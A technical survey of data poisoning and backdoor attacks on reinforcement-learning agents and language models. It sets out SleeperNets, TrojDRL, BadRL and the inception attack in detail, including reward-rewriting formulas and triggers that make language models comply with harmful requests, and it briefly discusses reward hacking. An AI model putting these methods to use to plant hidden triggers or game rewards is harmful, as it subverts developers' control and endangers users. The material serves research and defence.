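# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks on language and trading models trained with reinforcement learning

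## How reinforcement learning trains models and where poison can enter

Data poisoning is an attack that changes what a machine-learning model learns by altering part of its training data, rewards or environment. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Developers now use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error from numerical rewards, to train robots, game players and trading agents, and in the later stages of training large language models. Researchers have planted backdoors in all of these systems.

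In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) planted a backdoor in a trading agent. The agent traded Bitcoin against a dollar-pegged token once a day, in a simulator that replayed market data from the boom of 2020 to 2024. During training, the researchers added a marker to a very small share of the agent's observations and altered the corresponding rewards. Without the marker, the trained agent earned about as much as an unpoisoned one. When the marker appeared, the agent sold everything and bet the whole portfolio on a fall in Bitcoin, regardless of prices. The researchers chose that action because it could lose a lot of money in a rising market.

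### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning treats a task, including the Bitcoin agent's, as a Markov decision process $M = (S, A, T, R, \gamma)$, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$.

The state is the information the agent receives before it acts. In Gym Trading Env, the simulator used in the Bitcoin experiment, the state consists of market features, the agent's last chosen position and its actual current position, according to the documentation's *Environment Quick Summary*. Rathbun and colleagues used the daily opening, closing, high and low prices and the trading volume as the market features. The state is much larger in a FinRL Contest task that covers the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index. It contains 181 numbers: the cash balance and, for each stock, the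 price, the number of shares held and four technical indicators.

The agent's action is its choice of which position to hold next. Gym Trading Env's *Tutorial* labels positions by the share of the portfolio held in Bitcoin: 1 means everything is in Bitcoin, 0 means everything is in dollars, and −1 is a short position. For a short, the simulator borrows Bitcoin worth the entire portfolio and sells it at once, to buy it back later, ideally at a lower price.

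The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state after an action. Here the next day's prices come from the historical record, so the action changes only the agent's holdings. In a real market, a large enough order would also move the price.

The reward is a number the agent receives after each step. By default this simulator uses the change in the logarithm of wealth,

$$r_t = \ln\frac{p_t}{p_{t-1}},$$

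where $p_t$ is the value of the portfolio at step $t$. A rise from \$1,000 to \$1,050 earns about 0.049. If the agent is fully short and Bitcoin gains 10 percent, the portfolio loses 10 percent before fees and the reward is about −0.105. Logarithms add up conveniently: the sum of the rewards over a whole run is the logarithm of the portfolio's total growth.

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 days away counts about 37 percent as much as the same reward today.

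A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value in a state is the total discounted reward that the policy can expect from there onward, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_{t+1} \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

A related quantity, the action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$, fixes the first action to $a$ and lets the policy choose all the later ones.

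Training starts with a policy that acts roughly at random. The agent runs through an episode, in this case a stretch of trading days, and the program records every state, action and reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network so that it is more likely to choose actions that led to more reward than expected, and the cycle repeats. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that trained the Bitcoin agent, keeps each adjustment small so that one unusual batch of episodes cannot ruin the policy.

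Nothing in this loop checks whether the records are genuine, and Rathbun and colleagues build their description of the attack on that fact. The victim believes the agent is learning the clean task $M$, but the attacker's changes have turned it into a different task, $M'$, and the victim's algorithm, working correctly, finds a good policy for $M'$. Someone who poisons supervised data can write the wanted answer directly into an example, but a reinforcement-learning agent picks its own actions during training, so the attacker generally has to make the target action more rewarding.

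### Language models in the same scheme

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, and the action as the next token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the transition is deterministic, since the chosen token is simply added to the text. The model already assigns a probability to every possible next token, and that distribution is its policy, so no separate policy network is needed.

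*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a coarser description, in which the prompt is the state, the entire answer is a single action, and the episode ends after that answer. Both descriptions fit the same training runs because the model normally receives one reward, for the finished answer. A conversation with many turns is closer to the trading agent's situation because both involve a series of decisions.

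| | Trading agent | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Market features and current position | Prompt and tokens so far |
| Action | Next position | Next token, or the whole answer |
| Transition | New prices, new holdings | The token joins the text |
| Reward | Change in log wealth at every step | Usually one score for the finished answer |
| Discount factor | Usually below 1 | Usually 1 |
| Starting policy | Random network | Pretrained model |

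A model's starting point matters for poisoning because a trading policy usually starts untrained, while a language model enters reinforcement learning with everything it learned in earlier training, including any backdoor. Reinforcement learning for language models also commonly includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, to preserve its general abilities.

### The order of language-model training

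In pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers to example prompts. This is where the model picks up the question-and-answer format.

Preference training comes next and takes one of two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the same kind of comparisons, without a reward model or trial runs.

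Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the newest stage. A program checks the model's answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running tests on code. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to one prompt and scores each against the others.

Developers use different sequences of training stages. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, study SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by PPO, and all three in a row. They also note that instruction-tuning and preference data often come from third parties, whose integrity the developer cannot always verify. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning's share of training compute has grown since DeepSeek R1, the model that made RLVR popular. Lambert puts R1's reinforcement learning at 147,000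 GPU hours, against 2.8 million for pretraining its base model.

### What counts as a backdoor

*PolicyGuard* (2026) gives a compact definition. A policy contains a backdoor if

$$\pi(\cdot \mid s) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{fail}}(s) & \text{if the trigger is present,} \\ \pi_{\text{win}}(s) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi_{\text{win}}$ is an ordinary well-trained policy and $\pi_{\text{fail}}$ one that makes the agent lose. One network holds both. The trigger may be a change to the observation itself, such as a coloured patch in an image, or it may arise from events: in a two-player game, a certain move by the opponent can serve. Many attacks ask for less than a whole losing policy and aim only at a single target action, like the short position of the Bitcoin agent.

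Some poisoning has no trigger and only makes the model perform worse. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) describes this as the aim of earlier poisoning attacks, with more targeted and stealthy backdoors coming later. A trading firm will probably notice a policy that performs badly everywhere when it tests the policy on past market data, but a policy with a backdoor can pass the same test because the past data do not contain the trigger.

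An attack on a finished model's inputs exploits mistakes that a properly trained model already makes, without interfering with training. In *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (2023), for example, an adversary active in the trading environment misled already trained agents into bad trades. Such attacks can be hard to distinguish from backdoors, so in the Bitcoin experiment Rathbun and colleagues put the trigger in an extra input that contained no market information. If they had marked the triggered days by changing a price or the volume, going short might have been the right response to the new figures, and the attack would have looked more like an input attack. A clean policy trained in the same way is the natural control. If it reacts to the trigger just as the suspect policy does, the poison has not changed the response.

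Reward hacking can happen without an attacker. The reward only approximates what the designer wants, so a policy can increase it without achieving the designer's goal. Lambert describes the reward in RLHF as a proxy at best, which makes training prone to over-optimization; one known side effect is a tendency toward longer answers. The same mistake is easy to make in trading. Gym Trading Env sets trading fees and borrowing costs to zero unless the user changes them, so a policy trained on the defaults could learn to switch positions constantly, without any trigger. This might be profitable in the simulator but lose money on an exchange.

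### The attacker's two goals

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the target action whenever the trigger is present and ordinary performance the rest of the time. Let $\pi$ be a policy trained on the clean task $M$ and $\pi^+$ one trained on the poisoned task $M'$. Let $\delta$ be the function that adds the trigger to a state, and $a^+$ the target action. Rathbun and colleagues write the two goals in *SleeperNets* as

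$$\text{success:}\quad \max_{M'}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \in S,\,\pi^+}\big[\pi^+(\delta(s), a^+)\big]$$

$$\text{stealth:}\quad \min_{M'}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \in S,\,\pi^+,\,\pi}\big[\,\lvert V^{M}_{\pi^+}(s) - V^{M}_{\pi}(s)\rvert\,\big].$$

For the Bitcoin agent, the first line measures how probable the short position becomes when the marker is added to ordinary trading days. The second measures how much the poisoned policy's expected earnings differ from a clean policy's on the same days without the marker. Both expected earnings are calculated on the clean task, so losses on triggered days do not count against stealth. The averages are taken over policies as well as states because training is partly random and two runs rarely produce the same network.

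The goal of making the agent go short on marked days competes with the goal of leaving its behavior on other days unchanged. The altered rewards can also distort what the agent learns about the days before and after the marked ones, and heavier poisoning makes that more likely.

When actions are continuous, as with a steering angle, requiring an exact match is too strict. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, instead use the distance between the agent's action and the target. For language models, the target is usually a kind of behaviour, such as compliance with harmful requests, because many different answers would serve the attacker equally well. Sanderson and colleagues define success as the probability that the answer to a triggered prompt falls within a set of undesirable behaviours. They judge stealth by whether a clean reward model scores the poisoned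 model's answers to untriggered prompts about the same as a clean model's.

A poisoned policy that matches a clean policy's expected return is stealthy only in a fairly narrow sense. Two trading policies can earn the same on average while holding quite different positions, and altered rewards may stand out in the training records even if the poisoned policy performs perfectly.

### Measuring an attack

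The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, but researchers measure it in different ways. *SleeperNets* runs a normal episode, adds the trigger to every observation and computes the probability of the target action. Sanderson and colleagues ask the model harmful questions that contain the trigger and check by hand whether it complies. Neither method measures how much damage the attack does. The Bitcoin agent, for example, could go short on every triggered day and still lose little because, as its developers note, it can reverse the position the next day and risks only one day's price change.

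Stealth is how closely the poisoned model matches a clean one when no trigger is present. For agents, the usual measure is the poisoned policy's return divided by the clean policy's. A ratio near 100 percent means the owner would see nothing wrong in the results.

The poisoning rate is the share of training data or training steps that the attacker alters, but the total it is measured against varies between studies. For the Bitcoin agent, it is the share of all observations in training. The SFT stage studied by Sanderson and colleagues uses 24,500 examples, but the rate covers only the 4,500 that teach the model to refuse harmful requests. A rate of 2 percent therefore means 90 poisoned examples, or less than 0.4 percent of the whole set.

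### Where poison can enter

Each of the things a model learns from, and each party that supplies one, gives an attacker a possible way in.

- Observations: an intruder on the training machine adds the trigger to some of the states the agent receives, as in *SleeperNets*.
- Rewards: the same intruder changes the rewards for those states so that the target action pays.
- The simulator: in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues consider a developer who releases a simulator that alters what follows an action and never touches the rewards.
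- Purchased or downloaded policies: Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an adversary who publishes a seemingly sound policy with a backdoor in it, and *PNAct* (2025) adds the case of a user who outsources the training.
- Preference labels: a supplier of human comparisons marks the worse answer as the better one when the trigger is in the prompt.
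- Prompts: Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, consider an attacker who adds prompts to the training set and leaves the checking program as it is.
- Shared answers: when several parties train together and exchange their models' answers, as in the setting of Blagoev and colleagues, a dishonest participant can send poisoned ones.
- Earlier training stages: a backdoor can already be in the model when reinforcement learning begins, and Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, name publicly uploaded datasets and pretrained models as two common routes.

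## Changing rewards so that a trigger controls the action

An attacker can simply give the agent a fixed reward for the target action whenever the trigger is present. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) used this method to plant the first backdoors in reinforcement-learning agents with neural-network policies. It worked on Atari games, but Rathbun and colleagues later proved that a fixed reward fails on some tasks. In *SleeperNets*, they replaced it with one that depends on how much reward the agent expects to receive afterwards.

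### Fixed payments

The attacker in *TrojDRL* cannot change the learning algorithm or the networks, only the states, actions and rewards that pass between the agent and its environment. Kiourti and colleagues consider a strong attacker, who trains the agent on a client's behalf and can also replace its actions during training, and a weak one, who supplies a tampered environment and controls only observations and rewards. Both use the same rule in triggered states, with $c = 1$:

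$$R(\delta(s), a) = \begin{cases} +c & \text{if } a = a^+, \\ -c & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The penalty for other actions matters as much as the reward for the target action. Kiourti and colleagues attacked an actor-critic algorithm, which trains a second network to estimate the value of each state. The algorithm makes an action more likely if it has a positive advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, meaning that its expected return is higher than the policy's average in that state. Suppose there are no later rewards. If every action in a triggered state received a reward of 1, the state's value would also be 1, and no action would have an advantage. If the agent instead chose with equal probability between a target action rewarded with +1 and another action given −1, the average would be 0. The target action would then have an advantage of 1 and the other action an advantage of −1,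 so training would shift the policy toward the target action.

The strong attacker forces the target action in half of the triggered states and a different action in the other half, so the agent always experiences both outcomes. The weak attacker has to wait for the agent to choose the target action on its own.

Across six Atari games, the poisoned agents took the target action 99 to 100 percent of the time when the trigger was present. In one case, poisoning only 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025 percent) was enough. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, an agent trained by the weak attacker lost a life after 26 triggered states on average, while an unpoisoned agent shown the same trigger lasted 723. Without the trigger, the two agents lasted 621 and 613 states. Kiourti and colleagues also trained agents to act at random when the trigger was present, by giving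 a reward of +1 for randomly chosen actions, but this took more poisoned states.

### Two tasks that defeat a fixed payment

For any reward $c$ and any poisoning rate, Rathbun and colleagues construct one task in which the agent ignores the trigger and another in which the poisoning disrupts the agent's ordinary behaviour.

The agent ignores the trigger when later rewards outweigh the payment. In the task that shows this, the target action earns its payment and nothing afterwards. The alternative leads to a state in which the agent survives and collects $c$ at every step. If the trigger is present at the start, the target action is worth $c$, while the alternative costs $c$ immediately and is worth

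$$-c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = -c + \frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is more than $c$ whenever $\gamma$ is above 2/3. Rathbun and colleagues put the threshold at 1/2 because they don't discount the first of the later rewards, but the conclusion is the same. At a typical discount factor of 0.99, surviving is worth $98c$.

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) gives a simple example in which one action ends the episode with no reward and the other earns 1 at every later step. Suppose the attacker adds a reward of $c$ for ending the episode and a penalty of $c$ for continuing. At a discount factor of 0.99, the later rewards are worth 99, so $c$ would have to exceed 49.5 before the agent preferred to end the episode. At 0.999, it would have to exceed 499.5. An attacker who doesn't know the discount factor or the rewards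 ahead can only guess how large $c$ must be.

The poison spoils ordinary behaviour when payments make the agent linger. Here a short road and a long road lead to the same finish, and the long road has one extra stop. An unpoisoned agent takes the short road because discounting makes a later reward worth less. In poisoned training, however, each stop carries the trigger with probability $\beta$, and an agent that obeys the trigger earns $c$ there. The extra stop is an extra chance of a payment. If finishing also earns $c$, the difference between the two roads is

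$$Q(\text{long}) - Q(\text{short}) = \gamma^2 c\,(\beta + \gamma - 1),$$

and the agent prefers the long road whenever $\gamma > 1 - \beta$. With a discount factor of 0.99, any poisoning rate above 1 percent is enough. If the payment is ten times the reward for finishing, any rate above 0.1 percent will do. The backdoor works in this task, but the owner sees an agent that takes the slow route even when there is no trigger.

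These proofs rule out a fixed reward that works on every task. An attacker may still be able to find one that works on a particular task, as Kiourti and colleagues did for Atari. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried a range of rewards on 38 backdoor designs for six standard control tasks and found no single value that worked for all of them. They then applied the ±1 rule to 13 combinations of task and learning algorithm. The success rate averaged 57.6 percent but varied widely. In a multi-agent pursuit game, the agents took the target action 2.8 percent of the time. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, success reached 99.5 percent, but the score on the ordinary task fell to 44 percent of the normal range.

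Ma and colleagues found that a larger reward for the backdoor action generally makes the backdoor more reliable but worsens ordinary behaviour. Their attack therefore adjusts this reward during training, raising it when the backdoor lags and lowering it when ordinary performance lags. Its success rate averaged 85 percent. The attack searches for a good reward by trial and error, whereas Rathbun and colleagues calculate the reward from the value of the next state.

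### Cancelling the future

Suppose an agent can sell or hold, and an attacker wants it to sell whenever the trigger appears. The discount factor is 0.99 and the reward $c$ is 1. Holding leads to a state worth 5, and selling leads to one worth 0.

| Reward in the triggered state | Worth of selling | Worth of holding |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment of ±1 | 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1 | −1 + 0.99 × 5 = 3.95 |
| 1 or 0, minus the discounted next value | (1 − 0) + 0 = 1 | (0 − 4.95) + 4.95 = 0 |

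With the fixed reward, the backdoor fails because the agent still holds and takes the penalty, which the value of the next state outweighs. A reward above 2.475 would have worked here, but another state with better prospects would need a larger one.

With the value-dependent reward, the attacker subtracts the discounted value of the next state from the reward for each action. If the agent holds, it still reaches a state worth 5, but the attacker reduces its reward by 4.95. This leaves 1 for selling and 0 for holding, so the agent sells.

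Rathbun and colleagues build this idea into a complete poisoned task $M'$. At every step the next state carries the trigger with probability $\beta$, and the environment otherwise behaves as it did before. Let $s'$ be the next state before any trigger is added, $x'$ the same state as the agent sees it, with or without the trigger, and $V'_\pi$ the value of the current policy in $M'$. The term $\mathbf{1}[a = a^+]$ is 1 if the agent takes the target action and 0 otherwise. The reward is then

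$$R' = \begin{cases} R(s,a,s') & \text{if neither state carries the trigger,} \\ R(s,a,s') + \gamma\big[V'_\pi(s') - V'_\pi(x')\big] & \text{if only the next state carries it,} \\ \mathbf{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V'_\pi(x') & \text{if the current state carries it.} \end{cases}$$

In the top line, the reward stays the same when neither the current state nor the next one contains the trigger. The bottom line is the reward from the sell-or-hold example.

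The middle line corrects the reward just before a triggered state. Suppose the agent moves from a clean state to one worth 5, and the attacker adds the trigger to the second state. The triggered copy is worth only 1, because an agent that sells there earns 1 and everything afterwards cancels. Without a correction, the action that led there would appear to be worth 0.99 instead of 4.95, and the agent would learn to avoid a good move. The attacker therefore adds $0.99 \times (5 - 1) = 3.96$ to the preceding reward, which brings the action's value back to 4.95.

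The correction is negative if the clean state is worth less than its triggered copy. The agent then no longer gains by taking the long road, because the correction offsets each chance of a bonus by lowering the reward just before it.

### Why the rule achieves both goals

Rathbun and colleagues prove two lemmas that hold for any policy, including a poor one early in training.

**Lemma 1.** In a triggered state $s_p$, the value of a policy equals the probability that it takes the target action: $V'_\pi(s_p) = \pi(s_p, a^+)$.

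The proof uses the Bellman equation, which breaks the value of a state into the expected immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. With the bottom line of the reward rule inserted, it reads

$$V'_\pi(s_p) = \sum_a \pi(s_p,a) \sum_{x'} T'(s_p,a,x')\big[\mathbf{1}[a=a^+] - \gamma V'_\pi(x') + \gamma V'_\pi(x')\big].$$

The two value terms cancel. The transition probabilities add up to 1, and what remains is $\pi(s_p, a^+)$.

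**Lemma 2.** In a clean state, a policy has the same value in the poisoned task as in the clean task: $V'_\pi(s) = V_\pi(s)$.

After the correction, moving to a triggered state is worth as much as moving to its clean original. The poisoning rate $\beta$ therefore drops out of the Bellman equation, leaving the equation of the clean task. This equation has only one solution. To see why, suppose two value functions satisfy it, and let $D(s)$ be their difference at state $s$. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that $D(s)$ is $\gamma$ times an average of $D$ over the possible next states. An average cannot be larger than its largest member, so the largest difference in absolute value is at most $\gamma$ times itself. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, the difference must be zero everywhere. Rathbun and colleagues reach the same result through the eigenvalues of the transition matrix, and for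 tasks with a fixed number of steps they work backward from the last step.

The theorems follow almost immediately.

**Theorem 1.** A policy is optimal in the triggered states of $M'$ if and only if it takes the target action there with probability 1. By Lemma 1, the policy's value in these states is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1.

**Theorem 2.** A policy is optimal in the clean states of $M'$ if and only if it is optimal in the clean task $M$. By Lemma 2, every policy has the same value in both tasks, so the ranking of policies is the same.

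Under this rule, the attacker's two goals no longer conflict, because the best policy for the poisoned task obeys the trigger and otherwise does the agent's job as well as possible. However, the guarantee applies only to the best policy, and real training stops short of it. The theorems also treat each state separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for clean and triggered states, so learning about one can interfere with what it has learned about the other.

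The proofs also assume that triggered states never occur in the clean task, because otherwise the same state would need two different rewards. Rathbun and colleagues expect the attack to still work if such states are merely rare. Each triggered state must also correspond to exactly one clean state. This doesn't restrict the attacker in practice, because the attacker sees the clean state before adding the trigger. The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the attacker knows the exact value of every state under the current policy, which changes throughout training.

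### Estimating values from finished episodes

The SleeperNets algorithm replaces the exact values with estimates. It waits until the agent has finished an episode but has not yet learned from it, and then picks a random share $\beta$ of the steps to poison. For each of them it adds up the discounted rewards that the agent went on to collect:

$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \sum_{i=t}^{\text{end}} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i.$$

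If the remaining rewards were 1, 2 and 3, the estimate at a discount factor of 0.99 would be $1 + 1.98 + 2.94 = 5.92$. The estimate from a single episode may be too high or too low, but the errors average out over many episodes. Rathbun and colleagues call this an outer-loop attack because it changes rewards after the episode ends. TrojDRL works in the inner loop and changes each reward while the episode is still running, before the later rewards are known.

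The algorithm then adds the trigger to the chosen observation and replaces its reward with

$$\pm c - \alpha\gamma \hat{V}(s_{t+1}),$$

where the sign is positive for the target action. This differs from the theoretical rule in two respects: the agent receives a penalty of $c$ instead of 0 for other actions, and the weight $\alpha$ lets the attacker subtract only part of the next state's value. A smaller $\alpha$ changes the rewards less, which may make learning easier for the network but can weaken the backdoor.

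The algorithm also adjusts the preceding reward. As printed, it subtracts the discounted altered reward, whereas the theory subtracts the discounted value of the triggered state. This makes the return of the preceding step too high by $\gamma^2 \hat{V}(s_{t+1})$. Lemma 2 therefore does not strictly cover the algorithm, and evidence that the attack is stealthy has to come from experiments.

The attacker also needs direct control over the victim's training process, as Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge in the published version of *SleeperNets*. They defend this assumption by citing 5,175 breaches counted in a 2024 Verizon report, although that figure is not specific to machines that train agents. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), Rathbun and colleagues themselves listed needing access to the training machine's memory among "unrealistically invasive assumptions".

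### Results on driving, robot and Atari tasks

Rathbun and colleagues compared SleeperNets with two attacks that use fixed rewards, TrojDRL-W and BadRL-M. TrojDRL-W, the weak version of TrojDRL, does not replace the agent's actions. BadRL-M is a variant of BadRL, a 2023 attack that uses a separately trained network to find the states in which the target action does the most harm, and poisons only those. BadRL normally optimizes the trigger, but here all the attacks used the same hand-made patterns.

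The researchers trained the victim agents with PPO and averaged each result over three runs with different random seeds. They tested several settings and reported the best result for each attack. In the table, success is the average probability that the agent takes the target action when every observation contains the trigger. Return is the poisoned agent's return without the trigger, as a percentage of a clean agent's return, capped at 100 percent.

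| Task and target action | SleeperNets: success / return | TrojDRL-W: success / return | BadRL-M: success / return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge, merge right | 100% / 99.0% | 57.2% / 91.4% | 0.2% / 100% |
| Car Racing, turn right | 100% / 97.0% | 73.0% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 98.1% |
| Safety Car, accelerate | 100% / 96.5% | 86.7% / 81.3% | 70.6% / 83.6% |
| Breakout, move right | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 97.7% | 99.3% / 84.4% |
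| Q*bert, move right | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 100% | 47.2% / 100% |

On the Atari games Breakout and Q\*bert, TrojDRL-W was nearly as successful as SleeperNets, which agrees with the original TrojDRL results. It fell further behind on the driving tasks. In Highway Merge, the agent should move left to make room for a car entering the road, so merging right at the wrong moment can cause a crash. Taking the triggered action can therefore lose the agent much more reward than in the Atari games, and a fixed reward for taking it often fails to make up for the loss.

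The trade-off between attack success and stealth is clearest in Car Racing. With an attack reward of 5, TrojDRL-W kept 96.2 percent of the normal return but succeeded 18.1 percent of the time. With an attack reward of 10, its success rate rose to 73.0 percent, but its return fell to 26.6 percent of normal. The long-road example has the same trade-off, although the Car Racing experiment does not establish that the agent was lingering to collect attack rewards.

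BadRL-M kept a slightly better return than SleeperNets on Highway Merge and Car Racing. On Highway Merge, this was because few states met BadRL's standard for a harmful moment, so it poisoned very little and the agent learned almost nothing beyond its ordinary task.

Results varied widely around these averages. TrojDRL-W's success on Car Racing had a standard deviation of 46.7 percentage points, which suggests that the backdoor worked in some runs and not in others. On Safety Car, where a simulated robot drives to a goal around obstacles, the standard deviation of the return was 25 points for SleeperNets and 31 for TrojDRL-W. With three runs each, the difference between their average returns, 96.5 and 81.3 percent, is weak evidence that SleeperNets is stealthier on that task. SleeperNets also had another setting to tune, the weight $\alpha$, which gave it more chances to produce a good best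 result.

Its perfect success rate across such different tasks is harder to attribute to luck. It is less clear how much of that success comes from subtracting the next state's value. The researchers tested this by setting $\alpha$ to 0, which removes the subtraction but keeps the correction to the preceding reward. On Car Racing with a reward of 10, success was 22.3 percent without the subtraction, 73.7 percent with half of it and 100 percent with all of it. On Breakout and Safety Car, success was 100 percent in every case.

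On Highway Merge, with a reward of 40 for the target action and a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent, SleeperNets reached 100 percent without the subtraction, while TrojDRL-W reached 57.2 percent. Rathbun and colleagues attribute the difference to the outer loop. The correction to the preceding reward could also have contributed, because TrojDRL-W has no equivalent.

Success also depended on the poisoning rate. With a poisoned reward of 40 on Highway Merge, SleeperNets succeeded 1.1 percent of the time when it poisoned 0.1 percent of the observations and 95.1 percent of the time when it poisoned 0.25 percent. TrojDRL-W needed a rate of 2.5 percent to pass 90 percent success, and it lost 11 percent of the return. SleeperNets also lost return at a higher rate. When it poisoned 5 percent of the observations, the average return fell to 77.4 percent of normal, although under Theorem 2 there should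 be no loss at any poisoning rate.

Most of the attacks used far less poison than that, because the researchers let each attack pause whenever its current success rate was 100 percent. SleeperNets could pause early and often, and it poisoned about 0.001 percent of the observations in Breakout, where up to 0.03 percent was allowed.

These results all come from simulations in which the attacker could place the trigger in the observation exactly as intended. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, trained policies in a simulator and then ran them on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser distance sensor. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, so it affected the camera image but not the distance readings. On the robot, the ranking was reversed, with SleeperNets succeeding in 21.3 percent of trials, TrojDRL in 34.5 percent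 and BadRL in 57.0 percent. Without the patch, all three poisoned agents still reached their goal in more than 85 percent of trials, compared with 91.1 percent for the clean agent.

In their comparison, Huang and colleagues may not have tested SleeperNets and TrojDRL in their original form, because both attacks depend on changing rewards and they assume an attacker who cannot change the reward function. Even so, the proofs guarantee the target action only in the triggered states of the poisoned task. A patch seen from a new angle, together with unfamiliar distance readings, produces a state that the agent may never have encountered in training.

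### Rewards that stand out

Rathbun and colleagues say the main limitation of SleeperNets is the size of its altered rewards, which the rule does not keep within the task's normal range. In the sell-or-hold example, an agent that holds in a triggered state receives −4.95, and the preceding reward can increase by 3.96. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, neither altered reward could appear in a clean record. The problem gets worse as the discount factor approaches 1, because the value of a state can then be many times larger than any single reward. If a task gives a reward of 1 at every step, a state has a value of 100 at a discount factor of 0.99, and the attacker would have to subtract 99 from one reward.

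Large fixed rewards have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Inception*, Rathbun and colleagues report that poisoned agents earned about 15 over an entire episode of Highway Merge, so a reward of 40 for a single step would be conspicuous. On Q\*bert, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A victim who knows the proper range can catch these by flagging any reward outside it.

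Many training programs routinely clip or rescale rewards, which can erase the attacker's changes even if nobody is looking for them. When Rathbun and colleagues forced the altered rewards to stay within the range of the ordinary ones, SleeperNets still succeeded 100 percent of the time on Breakout and 87 percent on the robot car task, but only 55.6 percent on Q\*bert and 1.5 percent on Highway Merge, despite poisoning 10 percent of the steps there. Poisoning more steps could also make the attack less successful. On the Atari game Frogger, its success rate fell from 45.9 percent at a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent to zero at 0.3 percent. Rathbun and colleagues responded with an attack that keeps rewards in range and also changes the recorded actions.

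## Attacks with less access to training

An attacker who can change rewards and observations in someone else's training run has usually already broken into the machine that runs it. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, argue that an intruder with that much access would not need a backdoor. Researchers have answered this objection with attacks that do without some of this access, though some of these attacks require a different form of control instead.

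### Poisoning fewer steps

Cui, Han and colleagues, in *BadRL*, let the attacker alter observations, rewards and actions, but only in the few states where the target action does the most damage. To find these states, the attacker first practises in a private simulator of the same task and estimates $Q^*$, the action values of the best policy $\pi^*$. The attack value of a state is then

$$V_A(s) = Q^*(s, \pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s, a^+),$$

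which is the reward the agent loses by taking the target action once and playing perfectly afterwards. In Breakout, this loss is small at the start of the game and large just before the ball reaches the paddle. The attacker poisons a state only if its attack value is among the highest seen so far. The attacker also tunes the trigger so that triggered and ordinary states push the network's weights in similar directions, which makes later training on clean states less likely to erase the backdoor.

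On four Atari games, Cui and colleagues used their BadRL attack to poison 0.002 to 0.003 percent of the training steps, and the agents took the target action in every triggered state. Without the trigger, the agents kept at least 93.9 percent of the normal score. In Breakout, showing the trigger in 0.47 percent of states during play cut the score by 84.9 percent. The perfect success rates may depend on details of the set-up, because Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, later measured BadRL's success rate at 89.9 percent on Breakout and only 49.8 percent on Q\*bert.

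The timing of the poison also matters. When Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TooBadRL*, inserted triggers from the start of training on the one-legged robot Hopper, the agent's ordinary score stayed near zero throughout. The attack they propose starts inserting triggers only once a statistical test no longer detects improvement in that score, and it reached a 98.3 percent success rate on the same task.

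Sparse poisoning is harder to notice, but the objection about access still applies. In BadRL, the attacker rewrites rewards, overrides the agent's actions, and also needs a simulator of the victim's task.

### Rewards within the normal range

Rathbun and colleagues designed the "inception" attack to survive reward clipping. It falsifies the record of what the agent did. After an episode ends, the attacker looks for a step at which the agent chose a good action, then adds the trigger to the stored observation and replaces the stored action with the target action. For example, if a car drove straight and stayed on the road, the record now shows that it saw the trigger, turned right and stayed on the road.

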